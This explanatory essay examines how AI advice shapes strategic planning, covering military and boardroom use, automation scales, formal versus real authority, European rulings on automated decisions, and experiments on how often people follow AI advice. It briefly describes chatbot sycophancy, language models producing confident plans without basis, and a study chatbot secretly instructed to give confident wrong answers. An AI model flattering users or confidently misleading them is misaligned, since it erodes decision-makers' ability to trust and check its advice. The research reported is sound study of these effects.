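# Decision support versus decision-making: how AI advice shapes strategic planning

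## Strategic planning and the places where AI enters it

Strategic planning means choosing an organisation's main aims and deciding broadly how to use its resources to reach them. Examples include a government setting defence policy for the next decade and a company deciding whether to enter a new market or buy a rival. Planners usually work under uncertainty and may not learn for years how well they chose. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) defines strategy as a calculation about ends and means "under conditions of interaction and uncertainty". Interaction here means that opponents, rivals and partners respond to the plan.

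Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) in strategic planning, mostly as decision support systems. These systems supply information, forecasts, options or recommendations to a person who has the right to choose. With a decision-making system, the output becomes the decision unless someone intervenes. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while effective influence is how far the decision would have differed if the advice had been different or absent. Both human advisers and software can have a great deal of effective influence without formal authority.

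### The stages of planning

Strategic planning can be divided into six stages, though consultancies, armies and ministries divide it differently. For example, the board of a medical device maker that sells only at home might set an aim of earning a third of its revenue abroad within ten years. Staff then assess the situation, including foreign demand, regulation, rivals and the company's own cash. From this they draft courses of action, the alternative plans that go before a decision-maker. One might be to build a factory in Brazil, another to buy a distributor in Poland. Staff compare the plans on cost, risk and fit with the aim, and the board chooses. Later the board reviews the results and adjusts the plan, or goes back and changes the aim.

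*Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) describes the military decision-making process, a formal version of strategic planning, as a structured framework for deriving, evaluating and executing courses of action. Real work is less orderly, and *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026), which draws on Canter's experience as a staff officer in the White House and the Pentagon, notes that some tasks reach the staff by word of mouth or only partly formed. Whoever turns such a task into a defined problem is already setting some of the plan's aims.

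AI can contribute at every stage.

| Stage | What an AI system can supply | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Set aims | Questions for leaders, summaries of past commitments, draft wording for goals | Leaders, who adopt or reject the aims |
| Assess the situation | Summaries of documents, forecasts, lists of risks and gaps | Analysts and planning staff, who brief the leaders |
| Draft courses of action | A list of options, a draft plan for each | Planning staff, who shorten the list |
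| Compare them | Simulated outcomes, advantages and risks, a ranking | Staff, who write the recommendation |
| Choose | A recommended option, objections to the favourite | The board, minister or commander |
| Review | Progress tracking, warnings, suggested corrections | Managers, and leaders if the plan must change |

Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), a consultancy's report on senior executives, gives AI a role almost this wide. Its chart of the process has AI propose ideas, stress-test scenarios and even "identify the most optimal decision" before executives make the final call. The US military wants AI to do similar work. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a planning system called Thunderforge in March 2025, and the functions listed by DefenseScoop (2025) included drafting operations plans, running automated wargames of courses of action and comparing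 their advantages, disadvantages and risks.

At most stages, though, staff act on the AI's output first, and the leader sees its contribution in a briefing paper. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) gives an example. Gen. Randall Reed heads US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment. He explained that AI helps the command generate options sooner for Adm. Richard Correll of Strategic Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal. Correll considers those options while developing his own. He also promised to keep a "human-in-the-loop" for decisions involving nuclear capabilities, meaning that a person takes part before anything happens. That promise applies to the decision, but well before then AI has helped produce the transport options around which Strategic Command builds its plan.

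### What sets strategic choices apart

A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications has an easier time judging its software. It handles thousands of similar cases, it learns within a few years which borrowers repaid, and its managers broadly agree that repayment is what counts. The repayment records work as an answer key. The bank can check the model's predictions against them and replace a model that does badly. (The key has gaps, since nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.)

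Strategic choices provide little evidence of whether an adviser is any good, partly because there are few of them. Suppose one adviser picks the better of two options 70% of the time and another does no better than a coin toss. A test with a 5% chance of mistaking the coin-toss adviser for a good one, and an 80% chance of recognising the good one, needs about 37 decisions with known outcomes. A large bank may receive that many credit applications in a morning. A company that makes one major acquisition a year, starting in 2026, would not reach that number until the 2060s, and its advisers, software and probably its line of business would have changed by then.

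Even then, the outcomes would be hard to interpret. Nobody observes how the rejected plan would have gone. Results depend partly on how competitors react, so a sound plan can fail and a poor one can succeed because a rival blundered. Early results may also be misleading. In Hochfellner's military example, reinforcing one line of operations can bring local success while another runs out of strength too soon.

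People also disagree about what counts as success. Two directors may read the same forecast and disagree about a plan because one cares more about growth and the other about staying solvent, and no data set can settle that disagreement. Advice can therefore be bad even when every statement in it is true, because it may rest on a weighting of aims that the leaders would reject if they noticed it.

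When people can't check advice against a known answer, they tend to judge it by whether the reasoning is coherent and the paper looks thorough. AI makes that test less reliable. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine argues that the ability to produce sophisticated assessments and plausible courses of action may stop distinguishing strategic experts from people with access to a capable system. If so, a polished paper is no longer much evidence that someone who understood the problem wrote it.

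The difficulty is uneven, because many parts of a strategic plan do have answers that can be checked. Reed's command also uses AI to predict where weather and sea states will slow a shipment, and it can compare those forecasts with the conditions the ships met. Staff can check a budget's arithmetic the same afternoon. Canter makes a similar distinction in the Pentagon's paperwork between predictable, data-rich work, where automated processes do best, and many strategic assignments, which are ambiguous and call for qualitative analysis. Research on AI advice therefore concentrates on tasks with known answers, such as scoring loans or identifying targets. That research can show how people treat a machine's advice, but they may not treat it the same way when nobody can check the answer.

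### From decision support systems to language models

Managers used computers for planning long before chatbots existed. Studies of organisational decision-making at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in the late 1950s and early 1960s supplied much of the theory behind decision support systems, which had become a research field of their own by the mid-1970s. A typical system connected a database to a model, such as a sales forecast, and let a manager who couldn't program ask what would happen if a price or a budget changed. An early framework divided decision-making into four phases: intelligence (finding a situation that calls for a decision), design (developing alternatives), choice and implementation. The six stages above divide the same sequence more finely.

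Executive information systems for senior managers and group systems for teams followed in the 1980s. Some of the clearest successes were in daily operations. In 1987 Texas Instruments completed a system that helped United Airlines assign aircraft to gates, beginning with O'Hare airport in Chicago and Stapleton in Denver. The system is reputed to have cut delays substantially. Gate assignment is far removed from strategic planning, because the problem recurs every day and a bad answer visibly leaves an aircraft waiting on the tarmac.

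One later classification sorts these systems by their relation to the user. A passive system only organises information, while an active one proposes a solution. A cooperative system also lets the user revise the proposal and send it back. Older software could support this exchange mainly for problems that a specialist had already expressed as variables, rules or equations. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and respond in ordinary language, largely removed that requirement. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a director has been able to give an LLM a board paper and ask for alternatives that no programmer specified in advance. The change is greatest in setting aims and drafting options, where older systems helped least.

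### Current use in NATO and in boardrooms

NATO's Maven Smart System connects the alliance's command and control systems on one platform, where staff can run AI models over the combined data. It descends from Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Google, the first contractor, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests (AFCEA, *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, 2026). Palantir makes the current system, which US forces have reportedly used in the war with Iran. NATO completed its purchase on 25 March 2025. NATO (2025) listed planning among the intended uses, along with intelligence, targeting and faster decisions, and mentioned large language models among the tools.

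According to NATO (2026), the system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, after meeting all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) dates the press release to 30 June. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre carried the story again on 12 August, which is probably why some accounts, including Military Strategy Magazine's, place the declaration in August.

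By then staff had used Maven in Steadfast Deterrence, a large exercise that ended on 13 May and trained headquarters at the strategic and operational levels. NATO (2026) reports nearly 550 Maven users at the Joint Warfare Centre alone. They used it partly to automate the exercise itself, including the script of events and the opposing force's responses. The system's director told AFCEA, a military communications association, that it has more than 10,000 users across the alliance (*NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*). All of these figures measure adoption and technical readiness, but they do not show how much Maven's output changes a commander's plan.

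Most senior people in business use AI lightly. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week, and a quarter reported no use. Zillman (2026), in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves*, reports that 7% of those surveyed used AI for more than five hours in a typical week.

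AI use appears more common in Capgemini's survey of 500 top executives, conducted in August and September 2025. Of these executives, 17% actively used AI to support strategic decisions, as standard practice at several stages, and another 42% used it for isolated decisions. Capgemini sells AI services, so its figures warrant some caution. But both surveys can be right, because an executive may consult a chatbot about an acquisition and still spend very little time using it.

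The hours executives spend using AI themselves also understate its influence on their decisions, because even an executive who never uses a chatbot may be choosing among options that support staff drafted with one. Richard Goff, chief procurement officer at the insurance company Willis Towers Watson, told Capgemini that AI is something "we use individually or through our support teams", for instance to prepare material for senior committees, and that it is not yet part of live discussion.

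Some boards have gone further. Capgemini describes the chair of a Finnish company who used ChatGPT during board meetings to test assumptions and generate alternatives to management's proposals. A Swiss chair used it before meetings to draw up decision options from the board papers. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its uses include planning the agenda, before there are any options to vote on. Boards rarely give AI a vote, and doing so is legally doubtful. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave a vote to a system called SKAI in 2025, but the country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law.

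### Five terms for errors in advice and judgment

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, a driver follows the satnav down a road despite a sign saying it is closed. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. After one bad detour, the same driver switches the satnav off for good and spends more time in traffic as a result.

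Whether trust in AI is automation bias, or distrust is algorithm aversion, depends on how accurate the AI is. In August 2026 the research company Charter surveyed US office workers who use AI, and 32.8% of the executives said they trusted it more than their own judgment. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, notes that this was twice the rate among rank-and-file workers, but that the survey did not measure whether executives follow the advice when the stakes are high. Their trust would be automation bias only if it exceeded what the AI's accuracy justifies. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), Maven's director complained about mid-level officers who would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". Their reluctance is algorithm aversion only if Maven's advice would lead them to better results.

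Anchoring occurs when the first number people see influences their later estimates. A high asking price tends to raise a buyer's estimate of what a house is worth, and the first forecast in a draft budget can affect a planning team in the same way. Framing means presenting the same facts in different ways, which can change people's choices. Shoppers may prefer mince labelled "80% lean" to identical mince labelled "20% fat". Similarly, the person or AI writing a plan's summary chooses whether to report a 70% chance of success or a 30% chance of failure.

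Sycophancy is a fault in the model, a tendency to agree with what its user seems to think or want. A chatbot may answer yes both to someone who asks whether it would be brave to quit a job and open a café and to a worried spouse who asks whether the same plan is reckless. A director who begins by describing the acquisition she favours gives the model a similar cue. Birchall mentions a director at one acquisitive company who asks the AI to argue against every deal. This reverses the cue, but the model is still giving its user what he asked for, and someone has to judge whether the objections are any good.

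## Where supporting a decision ends and making it begins

Suppose the board of the medical device maker meets every quarter to choose among plans that an AI system has ranked. For two years, the directors have approved the top-ranked plan every time. They hold the formal authority and the minutes record their votes, but an outsider might ask whether the directors or the AI system made those decisions. Engineers, economists and courts have proposed different ways to draw the line, and not all of these lead to the same conclusion about this board.

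Eight approvals in a row don't show whether a board checked the advice carefully or signed whatever arrived. Directors who studied every plan for themselves and agreed with the ranking nine times in ten would still have a 43% chance of agreeing eight times in a row. For directors who agreed only half the time, the chance would be 0.4%, so the record does make frequent disagreement unlikely.

### Levels of automation

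*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten-step scale of automation, now used well beyond underwater robotics, is one long-standing answer to where supporting a decision ends and making it begins. The table below paraphrases the version that later researchers usually cite and adds what happens at each level if nobody responds.

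| Level | What the computer does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
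| 7 | Acts, then always informs people | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs people only if they ask | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform people | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to people | The action goes ahead |

Decision-making systems, which need no approval, begin at level 6. The board's software is at level 4, or at level 5 if a vote automatically releases the money. Either way it counts as decision support, and it still would after eighty approvals, because the levels describe what a computer may do without permission, not how carefully people give it. An operator at level 6 who examines every proposed action and often vetoes one may have more control over events than these directors do.

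Level 3 matters more in planning than its low position suggests. If software narrows twenty possible markets to three and the directors see only those three, the software has already ruled out the other seventeen.

A single number also can't show which parts of the work are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, based mainly on the effects on human performance, and then on reliability and how serious a bad outcome would be.

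The device maker could buy a system that automates most of the analysis but none of the choice. It might collect tariffs and hospital budgets from forty countries without anyone asking, then estimate demand and the risk of running out of cash. The board paper would contain these estimates but no recommendation. Suppose the system underestimates Brazilian demand by half. The directors compare the plans themselves, drop the Brazilian factory and buy the Polish distributor. The system's error decided the outcome even though its automation of choice is only at level 1.

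Promises to keep a human in the loop, such as Adm. Correll's, usually cover only selection and action, and the four-function model helps show that they leave out the other two functions. The model doesn't measure how much the automated analysis influenced the final choice, because a fully automated forecast may confirm what everyone already believed.

### Tool, copilot and autopilot

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a newer study of AI for business strategy, sorts AI systems into three modes by how they share work with users. In tool mode, the AI helps when a user asks. In copilot mode, the user and the AI share the initiative. In autopilot mode, the user gives the AI the authority to decide. The researchers built a copilot called Aristotle because they reasoned that structured tasks suit automation, while new, high-stakes decisions need a manager's judgment.

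The researchers then gave 976 managers a strategy problem about a start-up that wants to reduce food waste. Some managers worked without AI, some used a general chatbot (GPT-4o) and some used a simplified Aristotle. The researchers later used language models to sort 1,273 messages from 603 participants by what the user wanted. In 32% of first messages, users handed over the whole task, while in 27% they asked for an evaluation or a refinement. By the third message, those shares were 19% and 37%.

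Part of that change may have occurred because the 39% of participants who sent only one message, who were the likeliest to hand over the task, had dropped out of the count by then. Among managers with doctorates, 64% of those using Aristotle asked a single question, against 34% of those using the general chatbot. The doctorate holders with Aristotle also raised their estimates of the venture's chance of success by about eight percentage points more than those without AI, with no clear gain in the quality of their strategies. Managers with at least ten years' experience more often used Aristotle to check and refine their work, and expert judges saw an improvement. Both subgroups were small, at 113 and 184 people, so the contrast needs repeating before companies rely on it.

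The messages show that a product's mode depends partly on the user, since some people will use a product designed as a copilot as if it were an autopilot. But a request for a complete strategy shows only that someone delegated the drafting. A director can ask for a whole plan, read it closely and reject it. To tell whether the device maker's directors have also delegated the decision, an observer would have to know what they could and would have rejected.

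### Formal and real authority

Economists found the same problem in firms without AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A leader has the right to overrule her adviser, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims don't conflict too much, she does better to approve what he proposes, which gives him real authority without formal authority.

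In their model, a leader and an adviser face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates. With probability E, the leader learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser learns this with probability e. When the leader is informed, she picks her own favourite and can ignore him. When only the adviser is informed, he recommends his favourite and she accepts it. When neither is informed, nothing goes ahead, because a blind choice could be disastrous.

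The adviser's recommendation therefore settles (1 − E)e of the cases. Take a busy leader with E = 0.2 and a well-informed adviser with e = 0.9. She decides 20% of cases on her own knowledge, his recommendation settles 72%, and 8% end without a project. If she finds time to raise E to 0.5, his share falls to 45%, even though both job titles stay the same.

All this assumes that the leader's and adviser's aims are close enough for her to accept his advice. If his favourite project were likely to harm her, she would refuse it. Aghion and Tirole measure this closeness with a congruence parameter, α. In the simplest version of their model, only two projects are worth considering, and α is the probability that the leader and adviser favour the same one. If α is 0.7, then in 30% of the cases he settles, or 21.6% of all cases, she approves his project when she would have chosen the other if she had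 known what he knew.

She is still right to listen. If her favourite project is worth B to her, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB with the adviser, or about 0.70B before the cost of her own research, compared with 0.2B without him. The same formula implies that she has less reason to investigate when her adviser is better. The gain from raising E is proportional to 1 − αe, which falls from 0.79 when e is 0.3 to 0.37 when e is 0.9. A leader can therefore become less involved in her own decisions without being lazy or gullible.

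Overload and urgency have a similar effect because they leave the decision-maker less able to investigate. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors who get involved only once the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A board is in much the same position when it first sees a strategic question in a paper whose options an AI has already ranked.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the argument to commercial language models. A forecast is one input to a decision, but an LLM often supplies a proposed action together with its justification. If the system also sets the menu of options and describes the trade-offs, it can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. Park adds that, unlike a human adviser, an LLM comes with priorities its vendor has already shaped in training. The customer can adjust instructions and workflow but can't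 undo that training. Park calls this "stacked delegation" because the organisation delegates judgment to a system whose limits an outside company sets, and a board that buys such a system may have little idea what α is.

Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving an adviser formal authority is that he will work harder to find good projects if nobody can overrule him. A language model doesn't need that incentive, so the argument gives little reason to hand it the decision.

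The model also assumes that an adviser who knows nothing admits it. An LLM can produce a fluent, confident plan even when it has no good basis for one. If the leader can't tell such a plan from a well-founded one, she may accept a recommendation in the remaining 8% of cases too. The adviser's share then rises from 72% to 80%, and one in ten of the recommendations she accepts has no good basis.

Whether the device maker's directors were making the decisions depends on how often they knew enough to reject the top-ranked plan. If they did their own research before each meeting, they may have made all eight decisions themselves. If they had only the ranked paper, the ranking and the people who configured it in practice determined which plans were approved.

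### What the law counts as a decision

European courts have ruled on a version of this question for credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for instance where the person has given explicit consent.

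SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for her data and for corrections. The agency gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the contract decisions.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant, continue or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice also said that treating the score as merely preparatory would leave a gap in protection. The credit agency could refuse to explain the score because it had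 decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't know the method.

Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied this reasoning to an even quicker refusal. In October 2023 a man applied through an agent for an electricity and gas contract. He received a welcome email and then, within a minute, a rejection on credit grounds. KSV1870, the credit agency that supplied the score, argued that the score was only a recommendation and that the energy company alone had decided.

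The regulator found that the score had been the decisive criterion, and perhaps the only one. It concluded that both companies had made automated decisions, though only KSV1870's was unlawful under Article 22. The energy company could rely on an exception for decisions necessary to enter a contract, because it received at least 6,000 applications a month. Checking them by hand, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours a month, the work of about 18 full-time employees. The privacy group noyb (2025), which represented the customer, noted in September 2025 that the ruling was not final and that it expected an appeal.

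An Austrian court reached the opposite result that month. The public employment service had software that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the help they could get. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court held that the software did not make the decision. Advisers interviewed each person first and could see why the software had produced its result. They were free, and sometimes obliged, to depart from that result, and the software could not overwrite their corrections.

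The data protection authority had objected that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation whatever their instructions say. The judges saw no sign that advisers would do so, given their training and the checks on their work. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because the objection was about what advisers do when they are busy, and instructions and permissions show only what they may do. Research on how often people follow AI advice is more direct evidence of that behavior than a training manual.

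The lawyers Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that a credit score falls outside the SCHUFA ruling if lenders give significant weight to other factors. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to do this, so they think the judgment rests on a questionable premise. But a bank can refuse nearly everyone with a low score even if its contract requires it to consider other factors, and the Court relied on findings about what banks did.

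Lawmakers elsewhere have drawn the line in different places. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in taking it. California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts there only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

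The original 2024 text of Colorado's AI Act was broader, covering AI output that assists in a consequential decision and could alter the result, even if a person weighs it carefully. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires US federal agencies to apply extra safeguards to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum excludes AI in national security systems, and therefore much of military planning.

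These rules mainly protect individuals and seldom apply to strategic plans. When the device maker's board chooses Poland over Brazil, it makes no decision about an identifiable person. Article 22 might apply later, for example if the company closed a plant and used scores to pick which employees to dismiss, but it would not cover the decision to close the plant.

The legal reasoning is still useful for judging a board. A record of eight approvals out of eight closely resembles that of the banks, which refused applicants with low scores in almost all cases, and by the SCHUFA reasoning the ranking might count as the decision. The directors' best reply would come from the employment case. They would have to show that they looked at each plan before seeing its rank, understood how the software had ranked it and had real freedom to choose another.

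### Seats for AI in cabinets and boards

A few institutions have given AI systems a formal seat on their governing bodies. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, and would also join the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. According to the announcement, the system will analyse decisions as they arise and give technical advice. It has no vote. SKAI, an AI system on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, does have a vote, though its legality is disputed.

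SKAI seems the clearer case of a machine making decisions, but a single vote rarely changes the outcome. On a board of nine, one member's vote matters only when the other eight split evenly. If each of those eight independently has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, an even split happens about once in 200 votes. Advice that reaches all the members before they vote can move several of them at once. An adviser without a vote, such as the one in the Emirates, could therefore have far more influence than a voting member whose analysis nobody reads. The systems' titles show what each may formally do, but not whether ministers or directors ever changed their minds because of it.

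### The counterfactual test

A more direct way to tell who decided is to ask whether different advice would have changed the choice. Effective influence is based on this test, which applies equally to a forecast, a shortlist, a recommendation or a vote.

For a credit score, the answer can be precise. The Austrian customer said his score was 403, on a scale where higher scores mean worse risk. The regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde, inferred from a letter by the energy company that the company automatically refused anyone scoring 400 or more. If both figures are right, a score four points lower would have got him the contract. The regulator also cited a 2025 judgment of the EU's highest court on what companies must explain to people in his position. Under that judgment, sending a complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have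 led to a different result.

A company can't rerun a board meeting exactly, but it could give comparable groups of directors the same board paper with the top two plans in opposite order. If each group chooses the plan listed first, the ranking determined the choice. If both choose the Polish distributor, the directors relied on their own reasons or on something else in the paper. Changing the ranking can't reveal how the software influenced the decision before it ranked the plans, so a fuller test would also change the demand forecast or restore a market that the software had removed.

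Whether an adviser is supporting a decision or making it depends on what the leader's choice is compared with. In the example from Aghion and Tirole, the adviser settles 72% of cases, and in all of them the leader would have chosen differently if he had recommended something else. This figure measures how much she depends on him. If she had known everything he knew, she would have chosen differently in 21.6% of cases. A shareholder or a voter would probably care more about this second figure, because it measures how often her dependence leads her away from what she wants.

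Advice can properly have a large influence on a decision. A commander who changes a route because of a storm forecast is using the forecast properly. It would be more worrying if the commander also changed the route when the forecast contradicted what was visible through the window. For the board, a revealing version of the test would rank a plan with a serious, discoverable flaw first. Directors who usually follow the ranking but reject that plan are still exercising judgment, even if their voting record makes it look as though they approve whatever ranks first.

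The test can also miss influence when two advisers agree. Suppose the AI system and a firm of consultants both recommend buying the Polish distributor, and either recommendation would be enough to persuade the directors. Reversing only the AI's advice or only the consultants' changes nothing, so each seems to have had no influence, but reversing both would lead the board to buy something else. If the consultants drafted their report with the same language model, the directors have in effect heard one adviser twice, and testing only the company's own software will not detect this.

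## How often people follow AI advice

The counterfactual test is hard to run on a real board, but psychologists often run versions of it in experiments. They ask people a question, show them some advice and record whether the answer changes, or they compare people who had advice with people who had none. Published rates for following wrong AI advice range from about 4% to 80%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

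### Weight of advice

For estimates expressed as numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner at the medical device maker expects to sell 100 scanners a year in Brazil. An AI system forecasts 160, and the planner settles on 130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the planner stayed at 100, 1 if they adopted the AI's forecast, and negative if they reacted against it and went down to 90. If the planner and the AI start from the same number, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

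The weight also measures how much the advice influences the plan. If this planner's weight stayed at 0.5, a forecast of 200 scanners would lead to a final estimate of 150, and every ten scanners added to the forecast would add five to the plan.

Studies of advice in general typically report a mean weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. People usually favour their own view, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes this to confidence in their first answer combined with little trust in the adviser. But a mean can hide large differences between people. If seven planners in ten ignore the forecast and three copy it, the mean weight is 0.3 although nobody moved 30% of the way towards the forecast.

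Giving AI advice a high weight can be right. When the planner and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best estimate is halfway between their two estimates, a weight of 0.5. If the AI's typical error is half the planner's, the best weight is 0.8. A weight of 0.3 would be right only if the AI's typical error were about one and a half times the planner's.

People may give their own first estimate less weight when more than one AI system advises them. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a city manager who makes forecasts about municipal tasks. When an employer's AI and a personal AI assistant both gave advice, players gave only about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. At that weight, a planner who first estimated 100 and got 160 from both systems would end at about 140.

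### Cadets, civilians and enemy aircraft

Many choices are between options, not numbers. For these, researchers usually count how often people switch to the advised answer. A switching rate can't show whether switching was wise, so researchers also record whether the advice was right, which gives four outcomes. The labels in this table come from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

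| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

These labels describe single answers, so they are looser than the usual definitions, which depend on the adviser's overall accuracy.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by their wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten scenarios with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or fully hidden.

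In each scenario, participants first gave an answer. In most scenarios, they then received a message with a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The screen reminded participants of their first answer and let them keep or change it. The researchers randomly assigned whether the advice was right or wrong. The main comparison used only the five easier scenarios, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

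Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592), where a trial is one person facing one scenario. These totals seem to include every easier scenario with AI advice, right or wrong. Each person faced five easier scenarios, and about 45% of scenarios came with AI advice, which would give roughly 520 trials for the cadets and 1,580 for the public. The advice was wrong in only about half of these trials, so the percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it.

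A second analysis avoids this problem by using only the 870 trials with wrong advice, and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The cadets still made this error less than half as often as the public, with estimated rates of 8.3% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) for cadets and 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the public.

The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to believe. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups discounted right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But if only about half the trials contained right advice, these rates would mean that people rejected nearly all of it. The researchers probably counted everyone who didn't switch, including people whose first answer already matched the advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds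 right, so many of them must have agreed with right advice from the start. The figures are therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

The same way of counting may understate the difference in automation bias between cadets and the public, because people whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to wrong advice. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing. If both groups were as accurate in the experiment as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 11% of the time when wrong AI advice contradicted it, and the public about 35%.

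Cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's test record. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the message described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing, while the public switched about equally often in both. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. A test record is sensible to consider in real life, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the one still in testing.

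Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it, because people weren't assigned to West Point at random. ChatGPT was also released between the survey of the public in 2022 and the survey of the cadets in May 2025. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This is true of participants' first answers, but less obviously true of their decisions to trust an algorithm. Background in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group people belonged to. The cadets were volunteers at the start of their careers doing a simple visual task, so the result may not hold for a general choosing between campaigns.

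### A chatbot with hidden instructions

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a much stronger tendency to follow AI. Its three experiments involved 1,372 people and seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

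Participants with AI access had a GPT-4o chatbot next to each puzzle. They could use it as much as they liked or not at all, and they typed in the final answer themselves. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong one on the others. It always added a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was accurate, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was faulty, a loss of about 14 points (Shaw and Nave's abstract gives 15). They opened the chatbot on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people without the chatbot, even though about half of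 its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the faulty chatbot's effect. People copied a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot was faulty (79.8% of the 52.8% on which they consulted it), but accuracy fell by only 14 points. So in roughly two-thirds of those cases they would probably have been wrong anyway, often because the chatbot gave the answer they would have thought of first.

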